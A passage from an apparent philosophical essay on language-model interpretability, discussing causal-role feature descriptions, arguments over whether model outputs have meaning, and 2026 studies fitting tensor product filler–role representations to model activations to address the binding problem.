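The researchers also compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 features whose descriptions had passed both tests. The two descriptions were similar for 41 features. For 23, they covered different aspects that made sense together, and for another 23, the description based on effects was more general. The remaining 13 pairs had no clear relation. One feature responded mainly to text about competition in business and finance, and promoted words about war. Together, the two descriptions point to phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither suggests alone.

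It is also possible to make the opposite mistake and rely too much on a feature's effects. Ameisen and colleagues found a feature in Claude that responds when one number in an addition ends in 6 and the other in 9. From examples of ordinary text, they at first took it to represent any sum ending in 5, because of what came after it. Under both interpretations the feature promotes answers ending in 5, but only under the broader one would it respond to 7 + 8, so testing it on such inputs can distinguish the two.

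The text that activates a feature is connected to the words the feature affects. Some features seem "dead" because no text in a large collection activates them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote new prompts using the words these features affect, and the prompts activated 62% of the dead features from one part of Gemma 2, but only 9% of those from its MLPs.

These results favour describing features by their whole causal role, but they don't show that the role is the meaning. An atomist can treat the effects as extra evidence about what a feature stands for. Smith's counter would also defeat the combined method, which still looks for a pattern in the input and output words. Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that vocabulary-based descriptions may miss features that words don't naturally express, such as a token's position.

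### AND gates and meaningless outputs

Even a complete account of the roles might not be enough for meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have meanings only when someone uses them with suitable intentions. "A bat is stuck in the window" could be about an animal or a piece of sports equipment, depending on which one the speaker had in mind. They hold that language models have no such intentions, because the models process numbers that stand for tokens and are trained only to predict more tokens.

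Hattiangadi and Schoubye then grant, for the sake of argument, that conceptual role semantics is right about "and" and that a model follows the rules for it perfectly. An electronic AND gate follows the same pattern, since its output is on only when both inputs are on, but it can be part of an electrical panel that represents nothing. The rules give "and" its meaning only if the things it joins can be true or false, and they say that nothing in a model's output can be.

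A logic gate shows how little structure alone determines about meaning. A gate that outputs "on" only when both inputs are "on" computes "and" if "on" stands for true and "off" for false. If we let "on" stand for false and "off" for true, the same gate computes "or", because its output is now false only when both inputs are false.

As a reply to conceptual role semantics, however, the argument takes too much for granted. Piantadosi and Hill already say that a symbol means *and* only if it interacts properly with symbols for TRUE and FALSE in a wider system. A supporter of the theory will say that A and B get their content from their own roles in that system. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that A and B have any content, but they rely on their earlier argument about intentions, which a supporter of the theory need not accept.

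The Dallas graph also challenges Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument. They don't require a speaker to form intentions consciously, and in their account an implicit intention consists of connections from internal representations to behaviour. They contrast a person who thinks about the places in a question about New York with a model that only calculates which tokens go together. But Claude's answer about Dallas depended on an intermediate state for Texas, and replacing that state changed the answer in the expected way. They could still deny that the state represents Texas, but it is harder to maintain that nothing in the model plays a similar role. Their point that the token "bat" always starts from the same vector is also weak, because later layers can distinguish its uses, as Gemma's did with "May".

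Other philosophers defend meaning in language models without appealing to roles. Hattiangadi and Schoubye discuss an argument by Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen about someone who knows the name "Peano" only from a web page that wrongly credits him with Gödel's theorem. That person still refers to Peano, because other people have used the name for him. A model that learned the name from human text might refer to him in the same way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that borrowing a name requires an intention to use it as others do. If Mandelkern and Linzen are right, models' words can have meaning, but this doesn't support relational accounts, because the link to Peano doesn't depend on the model's other concepts.

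### Which connections count?

The Texas features in Claude are connected to Dallas, Austin, law and many other things. If all of these connections contribute to the meaning, the theory leads back to holism. If only some do, the theorist needs a principle for choosing which ones.

The theory has such a principle for "and", because two short rules seem to cover everything essential, but nothing similar exists for TEXAS. Having Austin as its capital is an important fact about Texas, but if the state moved its capital, people would change a belief and presumably keep the same concept. A model updated with the news would connect "Texas" to "say Austin" differently.

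Circuit researchers choose among connections to explain a particular answer. They keep the connections that contribute most to that answer, and they group features into "supernodes" by whatever shared property matters for that prompt. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during" and found no single feature active on all of them, so a "say 'during'" supernode would contain different features on different prompts. This approach is sensible for explaining one answer, but as a theory of content it would make a feature's meaning depend on which answer we wanted to explain.

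A theorist can reply that the boundary is vague and that sameness of role comes in degrees. I think this is reasonable, and the similarity score in *ADAG* shows how one might measure them. But the score depends on which prompts the researchers include. If all the prompts were about capitals, two features could have the same role even if only one of them also mattered in questions about law.

### The atomist's share of the graph

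Attribution graphs break with atomism less than they may seem to. Their nodes are named features, and the diagram of the Dallas circuit is easy to follow because we already understand "Texas" and "capital". Ameisen and colleagues want features that people can interpret independently, since otherwise we would have to think about all of them at once. This practical reason would hold even if the features' meanings depended on one another.

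The features' names are partly relational. "Say Austin" describes an effect, and researchers sometimes labeled the more abstract features in the middle layers only after looking at which other features they were connected to. But an atomist can argue that connections alone could never have determined the labels. Without any labels, the Dallas graph would show only how its features are connected, and like the AND gate it could fit many interpretations.

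A defender of a mixed theory like Ned Block's can answer that the graph always has some labels, because it begins and ends with words that researchers can read. The features in the middle might then get their meaning from their position between "Dallas" and "Austin". But those are connections to words, so someone who doubts that the model's words refer to places will also doubt that its Texas features do.

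## Representing who did what to whom

A complete list of the concepts active in an attribution graph may not be enough to tell what a sentence means. If a model represented a sentence by adding one direction per concept, "The dog bites the man" and "The man bites the dog" would have the same activation. So would the expressions 4 − 7 and 7 − 4.

In cognitive science, the binding problem is the question of how a network ties each item to its place in a structure. In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that a neural network could handle such structure only by implementing a system of symbols.

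### Fillers and roles

The simplest solution is to use a separate vector for each concept in each role, such as one for dog-as-subject and another for dog-as-object. The vectors for "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" then add up to different sums. But the model needs a vector for every combination of concept and role, and the list of vectors doesn't show that dog-as-subject and dog-as-object both represent dogs.

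*Relational Composition in Neural Networks* surveys methods that build the combinations from shared parts. In matrix binding, the network has a fixed transformation for each role, such as A for subjects and B for objects, and represents the subject x and the object y as Ax + By. A language model's attention layers do something similar when they transform information from one token and add it to another.

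In 1990, the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed a more general method, the tensor product representation. He called the items fillers and their positions roles, and gave each filler and each role its own vector. The tensor product, written ⊗, multiplies every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's vector and arranges the results in a table. Adding the tables for all the filler–role pairs gives the table for the sentence.

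Suppose the fillers are dog = (2, 1) and man = (3, 4), and the roles are subject = (1, 0) and object = (0, 1). We can leave out the verb, which is the same in both sentences. With a semicolon between the rows of each table, "The dog bites the man" becomes

dog ⊗ subject + man ⊗ object = [2, 0; 1, 0] + [0, 3; 0, 4] = [2, 3; 1, 4].

"The man bites the dog" becomes

man ⊗ subject + dog ⊗ object = [3, 0; 4, 0] + [0, 2; 0, 1] = [3, 2; 4, 1].

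Adding the two fillers without their roles would give (5, 5) for both sentences.

To find out who bites in the first sentence, we multiply its table by the subject vector, taking the dot product of each row with (1, 0). The rows (2, 3) and (1, 4) give 2 and 1, so the result is (2, 1), the vector for dog. Multiplying by the object vector (0, 1) gives (3, 4), the vector for man. If the role vectors overlap, we need different vectors to recover each word. For example, if the object vector is (0.6, 0.8) and the subject vector is still (1, 0), we multiply by (1, −0.75) to recover the subject and by (0, 1.25) to recover the object. These are the same reading vectors that separated cats from happiness in the earlier example.

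An activation is a list of numbers, not a table, so researchers add a linear transformation W that turns the table into a list of the right length, and a constant b:

activation = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b.

Matrix binding is a special case of this formula. With the two roles in the example, W can apply A to the first column of the table and B to the second.

### Replacing a model's activations with a formula

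Two papers from August 2026 tested whether language models' activations fit this formula. The larger study, *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026), used a method called DISCOVER. The researchers first decide what the fillers and roles are. They then train the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b to reproduce a network's activations as closely as possible. Finally, they replace the real activations with the formula's output and check whether the network still gives the right answer.

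The first tests were on small networks that copied, reversed or interleaved lists of letters. When each letter's role was its position counted from both ends of the list, average accuracy was at least 97% for every task and type of network. When all the letters had the same role, accuracy was poor except for networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, a task in which the original order doesn't matter. This control suggests that the method does not find structure in every network.

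The researchers then tested seven language models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 27B. They trained a decoder to reconstruct a sentence from the activation at its full stop, the first point at which a model has processed the whole sentence. For simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", the decoder made no mistakes with either the models' activations or those produced by the formula.

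The most demanding test used OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B on six tasks: arithmetic, logic, Python code and three ways of rewriting English sentences, such as turning an active sentence into a passive one. At every layer, the researchers replaced the activations for every part of the input that varied between problems. With roles suited to each task, accuracy was at most 2.4 percentage points below the unmodified model's.

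The formula also lets researchers edit one part of a representation. To move "clever" from the poet to the spy in "The spy helped the clever poet", McCoy and colleagues subtracted the term for "clever" as an adjective describing the object and added the term for "clever" describing the subject. GPT-OSS should then behave as if it had read "The clever spy helped the poet". Edits that moved an adjective worked 98% of the time when the task was to change the tense. Moving a relative clause worked 96% of the time, even though a verb in the model's answer had to change from singular to plural to agree with its new subject. Across 31 kinds of edit, the average success rate was 90%.

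Editing only a word's own activations was usually enough to replace it with another word. Moving a word to a new role worked much less well without also editing the activations of other words. A word's identity therefore seems to be fairly local, while information about structure is spread across the sentence.

### Word order and meaning

In the simple sentences, the subject is always the second word, so a good fit could reflect word order alone. McCoy and colleagues also tried sentences with more varied grammar, including passives. For the activations at the full stop, roles based on word order fitted much better than grammatical roles. But the edits to GPT-OSS usually worked when they followed the grammar of the sentence and usually failed when they followed only word order.

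The grammatical subject of a sentence isn't always the one who acts. In "The man was bitten by the dog", the man is the subject but the dog does the biting. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025) studied this difference in four older language models. In each model, the activation for "The lawyer saved the author" was more similar to the one for "The author saved the lawyer" than to the one for "The author was saved by the lawyer". When people rated the similarity of such sentences, they found the ones with the same meaning more similar.

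The information could still be present in a small part of the activation. To check, Denning and colleagues wrote sentences about giving, using 12 grammatical structures. They subtracted one sentence's activation from another's and trained a linear classifier on the result to predict whether the same person was the giver in both. They found little evidence of this information in the activations, but some of BERT's attention heads, which control how information moves between words, did reflect it.

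I think this test could miss roles that a model does represent. If the activations fit the tensor product formula, the terms for giver and receiver cancel when two sentences agree about who gave. When the sentences disagree, those terms leave a difference that points in one of two opposite directions, depending on the order of subtraction. The pairs that agree would then lie between two groups that disagree, and a single linear boundary cannot separate the middle from both sides. The similarity result does not have this problem, and it shows that who did what influences these models' activations less than it influences people's judgements.

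### What changes in the linear representation hypothesis

*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, August 2026) contrasts the linear representation hypothesis, on which an activation is a sum of single concept vectors, with what Zhang and McCoy call the tensor product representation hypothesis. On this second hypothesis, an activation is a sum of bound pairs, f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …, and the parts of one pair can recur in others.

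Zhang and McCoy fitted the formula to three language models and three text-embedding models, using sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef" with 77 occupations and five verbs. The formula explained 90% to 94% of the variance in activations for the embedding models and 64% to 74% for the language models.

They then used the fitted formula to construct several standard interpretability tools. One was a probe for the subject, which undoes W, multiplies the result by the subject's reading vector, and compares the outcome with each filler. Without further training, this probe identified the subject from Qwen3-8B's activations 99.7% of the time, compared with 99.9% for an ordinary probe. For the embedding model ModernBERT, the figures were 90% and 99%. The researchers also constructed sparse autoencoders with one latent for each filler–role pair, and these reconstructed the activations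 well. So when a probe or sparse autoencoder succeeds, the directions it uses may be products of fillers and roles.

However, a good fit does not show that the model shares parts between roles. Zhang and McCoy used filler vectors of at least 128 numbers for only 82 different words. The filler vectors can therefore all be linearly independent, and W can map chef-as-subject and chef-as-object to unrelated directions, so the formula would fit a plain list of separate pairs just as well. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg noticed a similar problem with their Othello probe. With 64 numbers for each of the 64 squares, it was just the ordinary linear probes in another form, so they based their main analysis on a version with 52.

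A stricter test leaves some word-role pairs out when fitting the formula. Suppose the fitting data include "scientist" as an object but never as a subject. If the model uses unrelated vectors for the word in these two roles, the formula has no basis for predicting the missing vector. A decoder might still place the word correctly by elimination if only one role is empty. McCoy and colleagues allowed for this by comparing their results with random placement of the unfamiliar words. Two such words can be arranged in two ways and three in six, so random placement is right half the time with two words and a sixth of the time with three.

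The formula did better than this for all seven language models at the full stop, and for GPT-OSS on every task except arithmetic. In Zhang and McCoy's version of the test, the variance explained in embedding models fell only from 97% to 95%. These results are the best evidence in either paper that the models reuse fillers and roles.

These results do not show that a model can handle a combination it has never met, because the researchers hid the pairs only from the formula. McCoy and colleagues mention earlier networks that were trained on "hedgehog" only as a subject and often made mistakes when it appeared as an object. They suggest that a network may learn an orderly set of vectors for familiar combinations but be unable to extend it to new ones. The kind of symbol system Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind would not have this limitation.

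### One concept, several directions

Binding could make a catalogue of features misleading. Suppose a model with m concepts uses matrix binding, representing the pair (x, y) as x + Ay. A sparse autoencoder would probably find 2m directions, because each concept has one direction, v, when it comes first and another, Av, when it comes second. Wattenberg and Viégas call these echo features.

In one hypothetical example, a layer uses a matrix A to add information about the previous word to each activation. If v is the direction for toxic content, the activation at a harmless word after a toxic one would contain Av. A probe trained on such words would find Av and might predict toxic text very well. But subtracting Av might do little to prevent toxic text if the model's next word depends mainly on v. This could help explain why the best direction for predicting a behaviour is sometimes not the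 best one for steering it.

Tensor products could produce even more directions, since m concepts can form m² ordered pairs. Many pairs, such as the survey's example of "inspiring architecture", would be too rare for a sparse autoencoder to find, even if both concepts were common. This resembles the problem of separate latents for coloured shapes, except that here the combinations can also encode which item has which role.

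Zhang and McCoy's constructed autoencoders show the duplication on a small scale. They have 159 latents, one for each of the five verbs and two for each of the 77 occupations. The labels would include "chef as subject" and "chef as object" but not the rule that connects them. Wattenberg and Viégas suggest looking for a single transformation that maps many features onto their counterparts. Finding one would be strong evidence of echoes and would help organize the catalogue.

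Some vectors may show only which items belong together, without carrying any information about the items themselves. A model that reads "Ann has the red key and Bob has the blue key" could give one label to Ann and the red key and another to Bob and the blue key, much as a database uses ID numbers. The labels could change from text to text, as long as those within a text differed enough from one another, so a sparse autoencoder might find no consistent direction for them.

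*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) describes a way to test for such labels. The researchers give a model two entity–attribute pairs and ask about one of the entities. They average the activations at the question over many cases that ask about the first entity, and separately over many that ask about the second. If the model relies on labels, subtracting one average and adding the other should make it answer with the other entity's attribute. The researchers compute the averages from half of the entities and test on the other half, so the change cannot work by representing a particular entity.

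Models may combine several such methods. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) studied nine language models on ten tasks and found that they retrieve items partly by position. Position works well for items near the beginning or end of the text but is unreliable in the middle. The models also retrieve an item through the item bound to it, such as Ann through her key, or through a direct pointer to the item itself.

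### Must the parts keep the same meaning?

Binding is also relevant to whether similar meanings can replace identical ones. Apart from their objections about truth and behaviour, Fodor and Lepore argue that similar meanings cannot explain how sentences get their meanings from words. People can understand endless new sentences because a sentence's meaning depends on its parts and their arrangement. This requires "brown" to mean the same in "brown dog" as in "brown cat".

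Fodor and Lepore state the requirement as the principle that anything that is part of a word's meaning is also part of the meaning of any phrase containing that word. They think the principle fails if we replace "is part of" with "is similar to part of". "Cat" is similar to part of "the leopard is on the mat", because cats and leopards are both felines. Part of that sentence is similar to part of "the explosion caused a lot of damage", because leopards and explosions are both dangerous. Yet "cat" is not similar to any part of the explosion sentence.

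This example shows that similarity can disappear along a chain of comparisons, but it doesn't fit their principle, because the leopard sentence is not a part of the explosion sentence. The loss of similarity is a serious problem if each use of "dog" only has to resemble some other use, but less serious if every use has to stay close to one standard. For example, if all uses of "dog" lie within 0.1 of a fixed point, no two can be more than 0.2 apart. Small errors could still add up in a long sentence. Fodor and Lepore could also reply, convincingly in my view, that the fixed point is then the real meaning of "dog", which is identical in every sentence.

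### Does "dog" stay the same from role to role?

A word's direction in the activations may change with its role. Dog-as-subject and dog-as-object could be at right angles, like Claude's vectors for the speaker's fear and the other person's fear. Undoing the effect of the role could still give the same filler vector in both cases. The formula assumes that each word has only one filler vector, so its success with unseen pairs is evidence for this assumption.

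The formula matches the networks' activations well but not exactly. Zhang and McCoy trained three types of small network to copy lists of numbers, then replaced the networks' activations with the formula's predictions. With familiar pairs, all three types gave the right answer at least 99.9% of the time. With unseen pairs, they did so 100%, 96% and 82% of the time. The formula also left 26% to 36% of the variance in the language models' activations unexplained. Some of that variance may be noise, but some may arise because a word's contribution depends on the words around it.

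The design of the experiments also favoured Fodor and Lepore, because the sentences were built from templates and used words that are easy to exchange, such as occupations. "Red" is a harder case, because it suggests different colours in "red wine" and "red hair". McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that a simple program could perform all their tasks perfectly, and that much of natural language is less systematic.

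They conclude that neural networks approximate symbols without fully implementing them. One reason is that, surprisingly, their decoder reconstructed more of the complex sentences from the formula's imitations (96%) than from GPT-OSS's own middle-layer activations (71%). They infer that the decoder had learned to rely on a symbolic structure that the model realizes imperfectly and the formula realizes exactly. But the formula also has an advantage because it starts from the words themselves, so it can restore information that the model's activations have partly lost. Even so, the decoder was trained only on real activations, so the imitations must resemble them closely enough for the decoder to work on them.

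Fodor and Lepore's argument requires DOG to be the same in every thought, but it allows DOG to depend on CAT. A relational theorist can say that each filler gets its meaning from its relations to the other fillers. If the transformation for the object role is a rotation, it moves all the fillers together without changing the distances between them. Reusable parts are therefore compatible with both accounts of content.

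A list of filler–role pairs records who bites whom, which a list of concepts cannot, but it doesn't show that the same DOG can bite or be bitten. To explain how a model represents a sentence, researchers need the fillers, the roles and the rule that binds them.
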